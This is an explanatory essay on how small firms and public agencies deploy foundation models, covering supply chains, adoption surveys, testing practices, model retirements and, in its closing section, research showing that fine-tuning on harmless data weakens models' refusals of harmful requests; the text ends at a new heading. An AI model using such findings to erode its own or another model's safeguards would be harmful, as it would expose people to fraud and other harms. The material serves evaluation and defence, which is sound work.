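# Responsible deployment of foundation models by small firms and public agencies

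## Who builds, who sells and who deploys a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other organisations adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting letters or writing code. Training a leading model costs far more than a small business or a town council could spend, so a fairly small number of companies, called model suppliers, train them, and most other organisations use the results. Suppliers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. A vendor builds a product on a supplier's model and sells that product, often to a public agency. A deployer is any organisation that puts into use, or builds into its product, a model it did not train. Both the vendor and the agency that buys from it are deployers in this sense, though EU law uses the word more narrowly.

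Responsible deployment requires small firms and public agencies to choose a model that suits the task, test the product, decide what it may do unsupervised, monitor it after launch and answer for its mistakes, even though they did not make the underlying model and can only partly inspect it. How much they can inspect and change depends largely on their position in the supply chain.

### One answer, followed back to the model

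Suppose a resident asks the chatbot on a council's website whether she qualifies for help with her local tax. The chatbot replies politely in a few seconds, but gives last year's income limit.

The council sees the chat window, its own web pages and whatever reports the vendor's contract provides. It can correct a page, post a warning or switch the chatbot off, but it usually cannot change the software.

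The vendor's program receives the question and searches an index of the council's documents for passages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. It then sends the model the question, the passages and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before any user speaks to it. If the vendor keeps logs, it can see all of this, including the model's raw output. The vendor can also reword the instructions, change the search or switch to another model.

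The bundle goes to a cloud host, the company whose computers run the model. The host's contract with the vendor determines whether the host stores the text and who may read it. The host can change which model versions it offers and may add its own filters. Some suppliers run their models themselves, in which case the vendor deals with one company as both supplier and host.

The supplier, at the far end of the chain, trained the model and can change it for every customer at once or retire it. If the vendor uses the supplier's own service, the resident's question reaches the supplier's machines. If a separate cloud host runs the model, the supplier may never receive the conversation. Either way, the supplier would have no reason to notice that the income limit is out of date.

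The wrong figure could have come from an old document, which the council can remove. The search could have fetched the wrong passage, which the vendor would have to fix. Or the model could have received the right passage and still produced the wrong number. The vendor can work around that with clearer instructions or a different model, but only the model's supplier can correct its tendency to make such errors. The council can't tell these three faults apart without the vendor's logs, which it will get only if it asked for them in the contract.

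### What a deployer can shape, and what it cannot see

A deployer first has to choose a model, and suppliers differ in how much they let a customer do with one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree. Less open models are available only through an online service, with some documentation and tools for adapting them. With more open models, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A deployer with the weights can run the model on its own machines, keep the same version for years and modify it directly. That takes engineers and hardware, so a small organisation will often rent access to a model instead. Suppliers also change their policies. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

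Most of the everyday shaping of a chatbot's behavior happens in the system prompt. The council's prompt might include instructions to answer only from the documents the model receives, avoid judging individual claims, and give a phone number when the documents do not settle the question. A vendor can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but they only influence the model's output, and the model may fail to follow them. Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned or learned in an older form, and it lets a clerk correct the chatbot by correcting a document. The quality of the retrieved information depends on both the documents and the search.

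Fine-tuning goes deeper. The deployer trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. It can fix a tone or a format, or teach a narrow task; it can also weaken safeguards that the supplier built in. (Xu and colleagues stretch the word to cover prompts and retrieval as well. The narrower sense is the useful one for safety, since only a change to the weights alters the model itself.)

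Limits on tools matter once the product is an agent, a system in which the model takes actions such as sending email or changing a database. A chatbot that can only read the council's pages can misinform a resident, but one that can edit benefit records can cut off her payments. The deployer can enforce these limits in ordinary software outside the model, so they hold whatever text the model produces. Human review, where staff check an output before anyone relies on it, is the most familiar control and probably the easiest to overrate, because it depends on the reviewer knowing the subject and having time to look.

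A deployer normally does not know exactly what text a model was trained on, even if it can download the weights. Suppliers publish summaries of their safety tests but rarely give customers the full set of test questions, the failures or the internal results. Laws have begun to require some disclosure. Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidance separates the documentation that suppliers owe to authorities and downstream firms from the summaries of training content that they must make public, and that California requires suppliers to publish safety frameworks. These documents can help a vendor rule out a model, but they cannot show whether the council's chatbot gets the income limit right. Somebody has to check that by testing the finished product on the council's own questions.

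Using a foundation model also reduces a deployer's freedom to choose another. Xu and colleagues analyse why in a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a supplier sets its fee and how open to be, and a deployer decides how much effort to spend adapting the supplier's model. By using the model, the deployer learns how that model family behaves and where it fails, which makes later adaptation of the same family easier. In the second period, a rival supplier appears and the deployer may switch. The first supplier's openness, in the form of published tools and configurations, attracts use in the first period but also makes the rival's model easier to adopt in the second.

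The supplier's fee and openness depend on how much the deployer learns from experience. If the deployer learns little, the supplier earns most by opening up fully, charging a high fee and letting the deployer leave. If it learns more, it becomes worth keeping, so the supplier keeps the fee high and restricts openness. When learning is strong enough, the supplier cuts its early fee and becomes more open again, though not fully, because the deployer's own experience now keeps it from leaving. Under some conditions, a small subsidy for model use leads the supplier to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more.

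These results are deduced from assumptions, without data on real deployers, and the model has a single deployer, whereas the council has a vendor between it and the model's developer. Xu and colleagues still give sound advice that a deployer should ask how much of what it has learned would remain useful if it changed models. The council may not like the answer, since the vendor holds most of the know-how. But the council can keep its own list of test questions with correct answers and a record of past errors, and reuse both with any model.

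### Small firms and their use of AI

Definitions of a small firm differ between the European Union and the United States. The European Commission's 2003 definition limits a small enterprise to fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or balance sheet total. Medium-sized firms have up to 249 employees, with turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Both groups, along with the very smallest firms, are called "SMEs", and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work, counts 25 million of them in the Union. The U.S. Small Business Administration sets its limits by industry, some in employees and some in yearly receipts. Its research office generally uses a limit of 500 employees, so a small business in the United States can be a large firm by EU standards.

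Official surveys show that larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 55% of large businesses and 19% of SMEs in the EU used AI in 2025. Across its member countries with data, the OECD (2026) reports that 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used it that year. Small firms are adopting AI quickly but still falling behind. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the International Council for Small Business, reports that use in the OECD area rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones between 2023 and 2025, widening the gap by 11 percentage points.

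The newest American figures on AI use come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest rounds as of October 22, 2026, and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that under 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used it in May.

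All these percentages depend heavily on the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services"; it now asks about "any business function", so the two series cannot be joined. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. European Central Bank researchers found that around 70% of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries had some level of use in 2025, but only 7% called it significant (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). A European Commission poll found 42% among SMEs and somewhat larger firms, but it also counted software that helps managers schedule and monitor staff (The Brussels Times, *EU firms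 embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026).

"AI" in these surveys does not always mean a foundation model. The EU's overall figure of 20% includes any AI technology, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts the share of firms that use AI to generate text, speech or code at about 9%. The surveys suggest that roughly one small firm in five makes some deliberate use of AI, and that many more have somebody who has tried it. Lack of expertise seems to hold firms back more than cost does. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports from Eurostat's 2025 data that 10.5% of firms with 50 to 249 employees named a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, while 5.7% named cost. Firms that lack the expertise to adopt a model are also unlikely to be able to test one.

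### Public agencies, where the workers went first

Some of the most telling evidence about public agencies comes from their staff. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. The survey asked them whether they had used AI in their jobs, including generative AI such as ChatGPT, and separately whether their organisation had adopted AI.

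| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| EU | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% |

In the UK, an earlier survey by members of the same team found 22% using generative AI in 2023, so the share more than doubled in well under two years. Most of the use is office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it and over half used it to read or edit documents, while direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. This offers limited reassurance, because office work such as an email about a benefit claim also reaches the public.

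Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, ran the survey in English everywhere and did not weight the answers. The sample is not representative, since 64% of respondents were under 40 and people who do paid online studies are probably more at ease with digital tools than the average caseworker. The usage figures appear to include people who had tried AI and stopped. A teacher or nurse may also not know what their employer has licensed, which would lower the adoption figures. By late 2026 the answers were more than a year and a half old. I would not rely on the exact size of the EU gap, 46 points, but the direction is the same in all four regions, and only a very skewed sample would produce that by accident.

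Written rules also lagged behind workers' use of generative AI. The British government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, but only 8% of the UK respondents had heard of it. More than half of all respondents said there was not enough guidance. Frontline staff used generative AI somewhat more than their colleagues (71% against 64%) but knew less about the guidelines.

An agency may thus be deploying AI without having decided to. When a caseworker pastes a resident's letter into a personal ChatGPT account, there is no vendor and no contract with the council. The council has not picked the model, written a system prompt or connected its own documents, and it has no log of what went in or came out. The letter goes to the supplier under consumer terms, the situation in which Esnaashari and colleagues see the most pressing privacy and security concerns. Human review is the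 only deployer control left, and it depends on a single employee who may not know that the rules exist.

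## How small product teams test and monitor what they ship

A company that builds a product on a foundation model has more control than a caseworker with a personal ChatGPT account, but it also has to judge whether the product is good enough to release and notice if it later gets worse. Suppliers' benchmark scores measure only the model's performance on standard sets of questions, so the company needs its own tests of the product.

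Small teams had trouble with testing even before they could rent capable models. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at startups, a municipal analytics office and other organisations that mostly developed their own models. One startup, which analysed videos of dogs, retrained its model whenever it collected more footage, and performance sometimes dropped for no clear reason. The startup could not afford to train several versions and release the best, as a richer company would have done. A real-estate firm had stopped using outside suppliers' models because it could not inspect them when something went wrong. Five interviewees relied on people to catch a model's mistakes, although earlier research had found that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

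Careful testing did not necessarily impress investors. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American startups. Many of them were careful with data and validation, and one startup had academics check its models independently. When two of the entrepreneurs presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed it as a "science project" or a high-school project.

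Most small teams no longer train a model, so they don't have to pay for retraining as the dog-video startup did. They can still see unexplained drops in performance, as it did, but the supplier now decides when the model changes.

### Ten ways to test a product

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 practitioners who work on products built on language models. Most used existing models through suppliers' online services. Their products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a voice interface for cars, a platform that generates maths stories for pupils and a tool for municipal services. Six of the 19 worked in organisations with fewer than 50 people, and seven in organisations with more than 500, so this is only partly a study of small firms. The researchers recruited through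 professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people already interested in testing.

They sorted what they heard into ten practices.

| Practice | What the teams did | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Informal checks | Tried the product by hand and judged whether the answers felt right | 12 |
| User feedback | Collected ratings and watched people use the product | 17 |
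| Expert review | Had lawyers, designers or other specialists judge answers repeatedly | 15 |
| Automated tests | Scored answers with software, sometimes with a second model as judge | 13 |
| Defining criteria | Turned words like "engaging" into something a tester can check | 14 |
| Choosing measures | Picked a few numbers they could explain or act on | 14 |
| Reusable tools | Turned one-off tests into repeatable ones | 11 |
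| Agreeing on aims | Held meetings to settle what they were testing for | 13 |
| Keeping records | Saved definitions, prompts and correct answers | 6 |
| Arguing for testing | Sought time and money for it inside the organisation | 10 |

The informal checks, or "vibe checks", varied widely in rigour. Some interviewees could only describe a gut feeling. Others were more systematic. One designer, who worked on a creative writing assistant at a firm of fewer than five people, ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters. She scored each reply out of ten for how well it matched the character's voice and recorded the scores in a large spreadsheet. The scores were subjective, but she could use them to compare prompts.

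User ratings were popular but gave little detail. A practitioner in legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down does not show which of several specific things went wrong with an answer. Watching people use the product was more informative. One team working on a voice interface saw that users were delighted by behaviour its engineers had thought was a bug. Nobody ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one interviewee called such suites "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Only six people described keeping records, although this probably requires the fewest resources of any practice in the table.

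### A bad score without a cause

The interviewees reported five main difficulties. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what to test for. Thirteen struggled to define a good answer, and thirteen struggled to choose a method. Ten faced practical obstacles, such as unstable services or experts who cost too much. The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 described, was that teams collected results but could not work out what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

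A very small team showed its training chatbot to a range of people, and a young Black woman said it seemed patronising. The team had not noticed this but accepted her comment. They could not tell from it whether to change the tone of the system prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. At a company that makes case management software, an interviewee asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the customer's documents support its answers. The best reply she got was that the team would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

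The second team is partly responsible for its trouble because it had not decided what score would be too low. No diagnosis would help without that threshold, and a team can set one before launch without any technical knowledge.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder, but logs help. When the council chatbot gives an outdated income limit, the vendor can check whether the search returned the current one. If it did not, rewording the system prompt is unlikely to help. If it did, the vendor can send the same question and passages to the model again several times, then reword the prompt, then try another model. This method works less well when components interact. One interviewee described failures that come from a combination of six components, which a team can find only by building a separate set of tests.

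Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three habits that they saw in the more successful teams. The first is to plan tests while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice and what it could adjust. One interviewee used a method from safety engineering that starts with the outcomes a team wants to prevent, derives requirements from them and ties every test to a requirement, so that a failed test can be traced to a specific requirement. The second habit is to keep a shared log of odd behaviour and spend half an hour a week turning it into new tests, with experts marking wrong answers and explaining why they are wrong. The third is to change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether the change was kept.

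The evidence for these habits comes only from the interviewees' own accounts. One team said it had saved weeks, but nobody measured whether the products improved. Still, the habits take little enough effort to be worth trying. Changing one thing at a time is harder than it sounds, because a team needs many test questions to detect the effect of a small change, and because suppliers remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its interface rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. A team that had tuned that setting now has to get the same effect through the prompt.

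### Whether informal checks are good enough

Van der Maden and colleagues think manual, intuitive testing may be a necessary adaptation to foundation models, whereas earlier researchers mostly treated it as a stopgap until better measures existed. Suppliers build these models for general use, but a deployer needs a model to do one job reliably. The same question can produce different answers, and users may reasonably disagree about which is best. Teams can't tell from familiar scores what to fix, and learning a new testing framework may take a small team more time than it saves.

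Lack of money is probably not the only reason small teams read answers by hand, since engineers at Microsoft appear to do it too. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and ran a survey there that received 332 responses, 182 of them about products built on language models. Although Microsoft has data scientists and shared testing tools, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort and 36.3% reported a lack of proper evaluation. The 2026 study misreports the first figure as a share of effort and the second as the share of teams that do have proper evaluation. The percentages are rough because fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied.

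Standard scores also appear to miss what users care about. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% had tested models informally and 86% had used a model that felt different from its scores. The researchers then used software to rewrite coding problems for particular kinds of user, and other models judged the answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing judged for a beginner, a model's win rate was 3% on the original problems, 6% when they were reworded without being personalised, and 77% when they were personalised. No human beginners judged the answers, so the result mainly shows how much the choice of questions can affect the outcome.

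Informal checks are a poor way to estimate how often a model behaves in a particular way. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The researchers said that a single answer gives a misleading impression. They often read five to ten answers to the same prompt to judge the range, but found longer lists overwhelming. One complained that an answer from one model could as easily have come from another. If specialists have this trouble, a product manager who tries four questions cannot know much about how the model will answer the thousands of others that users may ask.

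The argument supports relying on human judgement, but it is a much weaker case for testing informally. Somebody who knows the subject has to decide what to ask and what counts as a good answer, and playing with the product is a sensible way to work that out. But once a tester has noticed a kind of failure, the team can write it down, turn it into test questions and count how often it occurs. The designer with the spreadsheet had already done part of this. The interviews cannot show how much of the informality is necessary, because they did not compare the products of teams that worked informally with those of teams that did not.

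Microsoft's teams still relied on human judgement, but they followed a set procedure. Every team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released new features in stages, first to small groups inside the company and then to wider ones. About half of the survey respondents used a second model to grade answers, though some interviewees found these graders unreliable and had people check them. One engineer explained that a team changing models had to rerun its tests, try to provoke bad behaviour and get approval from an internal safety board before it could compare the old and new models on live users.

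A ten-person firm can release a product in stages, starting with its own staff and one patient customer. It can't form an independent board from its own staff, though it may find outside testers. It may also have too few users for a live comparison.

### How much 100 good answers prove

Suppose the council's vendor tests its chatbot on 100 questions and every answer is right. A chatbot with a true failure rate of p would achieve this with probability (1 − p)^100, which is just under 5% when p is 3%. The perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. If residents ask 10,000 questions, the chatbot could still give about 300 bad answers.

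After n questions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A vendor that wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 right answers in a row. If it finds one failure in its 100 questions, the upper bound rises to nearly 5%.

The arithmetic holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what people ask and the answers are marked correctly. Small teams often don't have a random sample. Some of the practitioners in the 2026 interviews struggled to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", where the user behaves as the designer expected. Once the product is running, the vendor can draw test questions from its logs instead, if its contract and privacy law allow it.

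Random samples are a poor way to find rare, serious failures. If one question in 2,000 comes from somebody about to lose their home, a sample of 100 will probably contain none, so the team has to write test questions about such cases. These questions don't measure the overall failure rate, but they show how the system responds to the people with the most to lose. If the system is an agent, the team also needs to test how it uses its tools.

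### When the supplier changes the model

After launch, users' reactions are a weak signal. Microsoft's teams found that few people press the rating buttons, and privacy rules often kept developers from reading customers' conversations. Some teams counted how often the model apologised, and one planned to measure how much users changed the model's text before using it. A small vendor with permission to read its logs can more simply store each question with the retrieved passages, the answer and the model version, read a random sample every week, and run the same test questions on a schedule. In the Microsoft survey, 29.6% of respondents had automated such tests.

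The schedule matters because suppliers retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. But on October 14, 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, which looks like half the promised minimum. It also said it would close Evals, its tool for testing models, on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their test questions there had to move them too.

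Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 60 days later. From that date, requests to the model fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Anthropic models on their cloud services, so a vendor that uses a model through one of them has to check that service's dates.

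Microsoft, which also hosts other companies' models, normally keeps a model available for 18 months and reminds customers at least 60 days before retiring it. At retirement, it can automatically move customers on its standard service to a different model. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. Customers can choose to upgrade as soon as a new default appears, to wait until retirement, or never to upgrade, in which case their product stops working on the retirement date. The replacement is usually available for testing about 90 days before retirement. Microsoft's government cloud typically offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between versions, so a public agency may get less time to test than a private firm.

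An automatic upgrade keeps the chatbot running, but the new model answers residents under the old system prompt, and perhaps nobody at the council or the vendor has tested it. If requests fail instead, staff may not notice. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public records of software projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and found that the software had hidden the error in 14 of 180 confirmed changes away from a retired model. One program meant to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

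Kim matched 5,139 code changes to model retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had two people check a sample of 300. After correcting for false matches, he estimated that 82% of changes away from models that had shut down by the time of the study came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs and many others as planned work that mentioned no fault, so not all of the products had broken. Only 27% of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown.

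Longer notice of a retirement seems to help developers act on time. They acted late in 89% of cases involving Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in 13% of cases involving an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. However, replacing that service required a rewrite rather than just a new model name, which may itself have made developers plan ahead. With six months' notice for an early vision model, 97% were still late. Experience made little difference in the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement.

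Replacing a model often takes little new code. The median was six added lines for products that only send prompts, 155 for those with retrieval, and 693 for the few with a fine-tuned model. Only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned a set of tests. Many of the projects are probably hobbies, and abandoned ones are missing from the data, so the figures do not apply directly to firms with paying customers. Still, it seems that developers find it easy to replace a model and seldom record whether the new one works well.

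An upgraded model can have a better overall score and still do worse on the questions that a small firm's customers ask. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three upgrades in OpenAI's range, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 benchmark questions, repeating each question 50 times to separate real changes from random variation. Where the overall score rose, by up to 7.3 percentage points, the newer model was still reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

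The vendor therefore has to compare the two versions on its own questions, one by one. Say it has 200, and the old version gets 184 right while the new one gets 176. The score has fallen from 92% to 88%. Whether that could be luck depends on how many individual answers changed:

| | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Net loss | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 14 | 6 | 8 | 1.8 |
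| Case B | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |

If the two versions were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The usual check, McNemar's test, divides the net loss by the square root of the number of changed answers. In case A that is 8/√20, or about 1.8, which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the drop is not clearly distinguishable from chance. In case B it is 8/√10, or about 2.5, so chance is a poor explanation. An exact calculation is safer with so few changed answers, and it leads to the same conclusions. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time in case A and 2% in case B.

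Case A does not prove that the new version is safe. The data are consistent with a true drop of anywhere from zero to about eight percentage points, and the vendor would need more questions to narrow that range. Meanwhile, somebody should read the 14 answers that went wrong. If several of them tell eligible people that they do not qualify for help, the vendor has a reason to fix the prompt or choose another model, whatever the value of z.

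Some answers will change even without an upgrade, because the model's output varies from run to run. The vendor can measure this by running the old version twice on the same 200 questions. If 15 answers differ between the two runs, then 20 changes between the old and new versions are not much more than the usual variation. The vendor has to make these comparisons before the retirement date, because it can't run the old model afterwards.

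## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning a model produces a new version that nobody has tested, so the deployer has to test it, just as it would have to test the replacement for a model that its supplier retired.

Suppliers train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when every training example is harmless, though in many experiments the refusals remained. The outcome depends on the model, on the examples and partly on chance, so a firm has to measure it.

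### How fine-tuning works

Suppose the council's vendor wants every reply in plain English, with the answer first and the source last. It collects examples, each with a system prompt, a resident's question and the reply it wants. Training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The software works through the examples in small batches, and one pass through the whole set is called an epoch.

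Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, the question and the desired reply in example i, and θ stands for the original weights. The sum is the loss. A reply that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Refusals affect the loss only if the examples include refusals. The model can therefore become more likely to help with fraud while the loss keeps falling, and the vendor will see nothing wrong in its training figures.

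Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. For that matrix, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, which reduces the hardware needed for training. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on a consumer graphics card, training at most 0.41% of each model's weights.

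A firm that has downloaded a model can do all this itself. It chooses the settings, can save as many intermediate versions as it likes and has to run every safety check. Alternatively, a firm can use a supplier's service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that the firm cleans and uploads its data, while the supplier trains the model, keeps the weights and hosts the result. The firm pays one fee for training, usually based on the amount of data, and another for use. Either route can also change the firm's legal duties, which the sections on Colorado and the European Union cover.

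Many firms don't need to fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a prompt with clear instructions, relevant background and a few sample replies may be enough. Retrieval is better for facts that change, such as the income limit, because a fine-tuned model may keep producing the figure from its training examples. Fine-tuning is more useful for enforcing a consistent format, for tasks that need more examples than fit in a prompt, and for making a small, cheap model good at one job. Bolli (2026), on Microsoft's developer blog, reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95% and cut running costs by 30–50%, but these are rough figures from a company that sells the service.

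OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells customers to set up tests first, hold back some examples for testing, and start with about 50 good training examples. If those make no difference, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt. OpenAI is now closing the service. It has accepted no new fine-tuning customers since May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training from January 6, 2027. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an OpenAI email telling developers that prompting is now "cheaper and faster". Google still offered a fine-tuning service in May, as did Amazon for Anthropic's Claude models.

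### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, based on what the suppliers' own policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm. After one epoch on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened the safeguards somewhat less. Llama-2's safeguards generally weakened more when the researchers departed from the recommended training settings.

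Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples. They gave every version 288 harmful requests, and another model judged whether it complied. In 84 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for weakened refusal.

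| Model and method | Compliance before | After, where refusal weakened (versions) | After, where it held (versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
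| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LoRA | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% (9) | none |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% (9) | none |

The effect on refusal depended mostly on the choice of training examples. Across seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed typically changed compliance by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

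Qi and colleagues suggested that a model might forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity, then applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still separated the two almost perfectly, even in the version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the reply, the internal activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones. So the distinction was still in the model, but it led to a refusal less often.

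The type of example matters, perhaps because the Alpaca and Dolly datasets train a model to start helping with almost any request, while exam questions call for a narrow kind of answer. An archive of customer-service conversations is probably closer to Alpaca because it is full of requests and helpful replies.

A firm shouldn't count on narrow training examples being safe, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, the same set of maths problems that left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in settings or tests could explain the conflict. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a way to prevent such losses, and a large loss makes that method look more useful.

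### Medical, legal and financial examples

Paramkusham fine-tuned three small models on 9,502 healthcare examples or 15,000 legal or financial ones, and repeated each run three times. He then counted how often the models failed to refuse 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After healthcare | After legal | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

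These rises are modest, and some of the replies may have been useless rather than harmful. The third model, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before training, so training could not reduce its refusals. Truthfulness changed separately from refusals. Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after healthcare training, while Llama's rose by about two points after legal or financial training.

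A clinic might instead download a medical model that someone else has fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure, including how it handled contradictions.

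Medical training can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A clinic choosing a medical model would need to see a safety comparison with the original model, or run one itself.

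### Narrow training with wider effects

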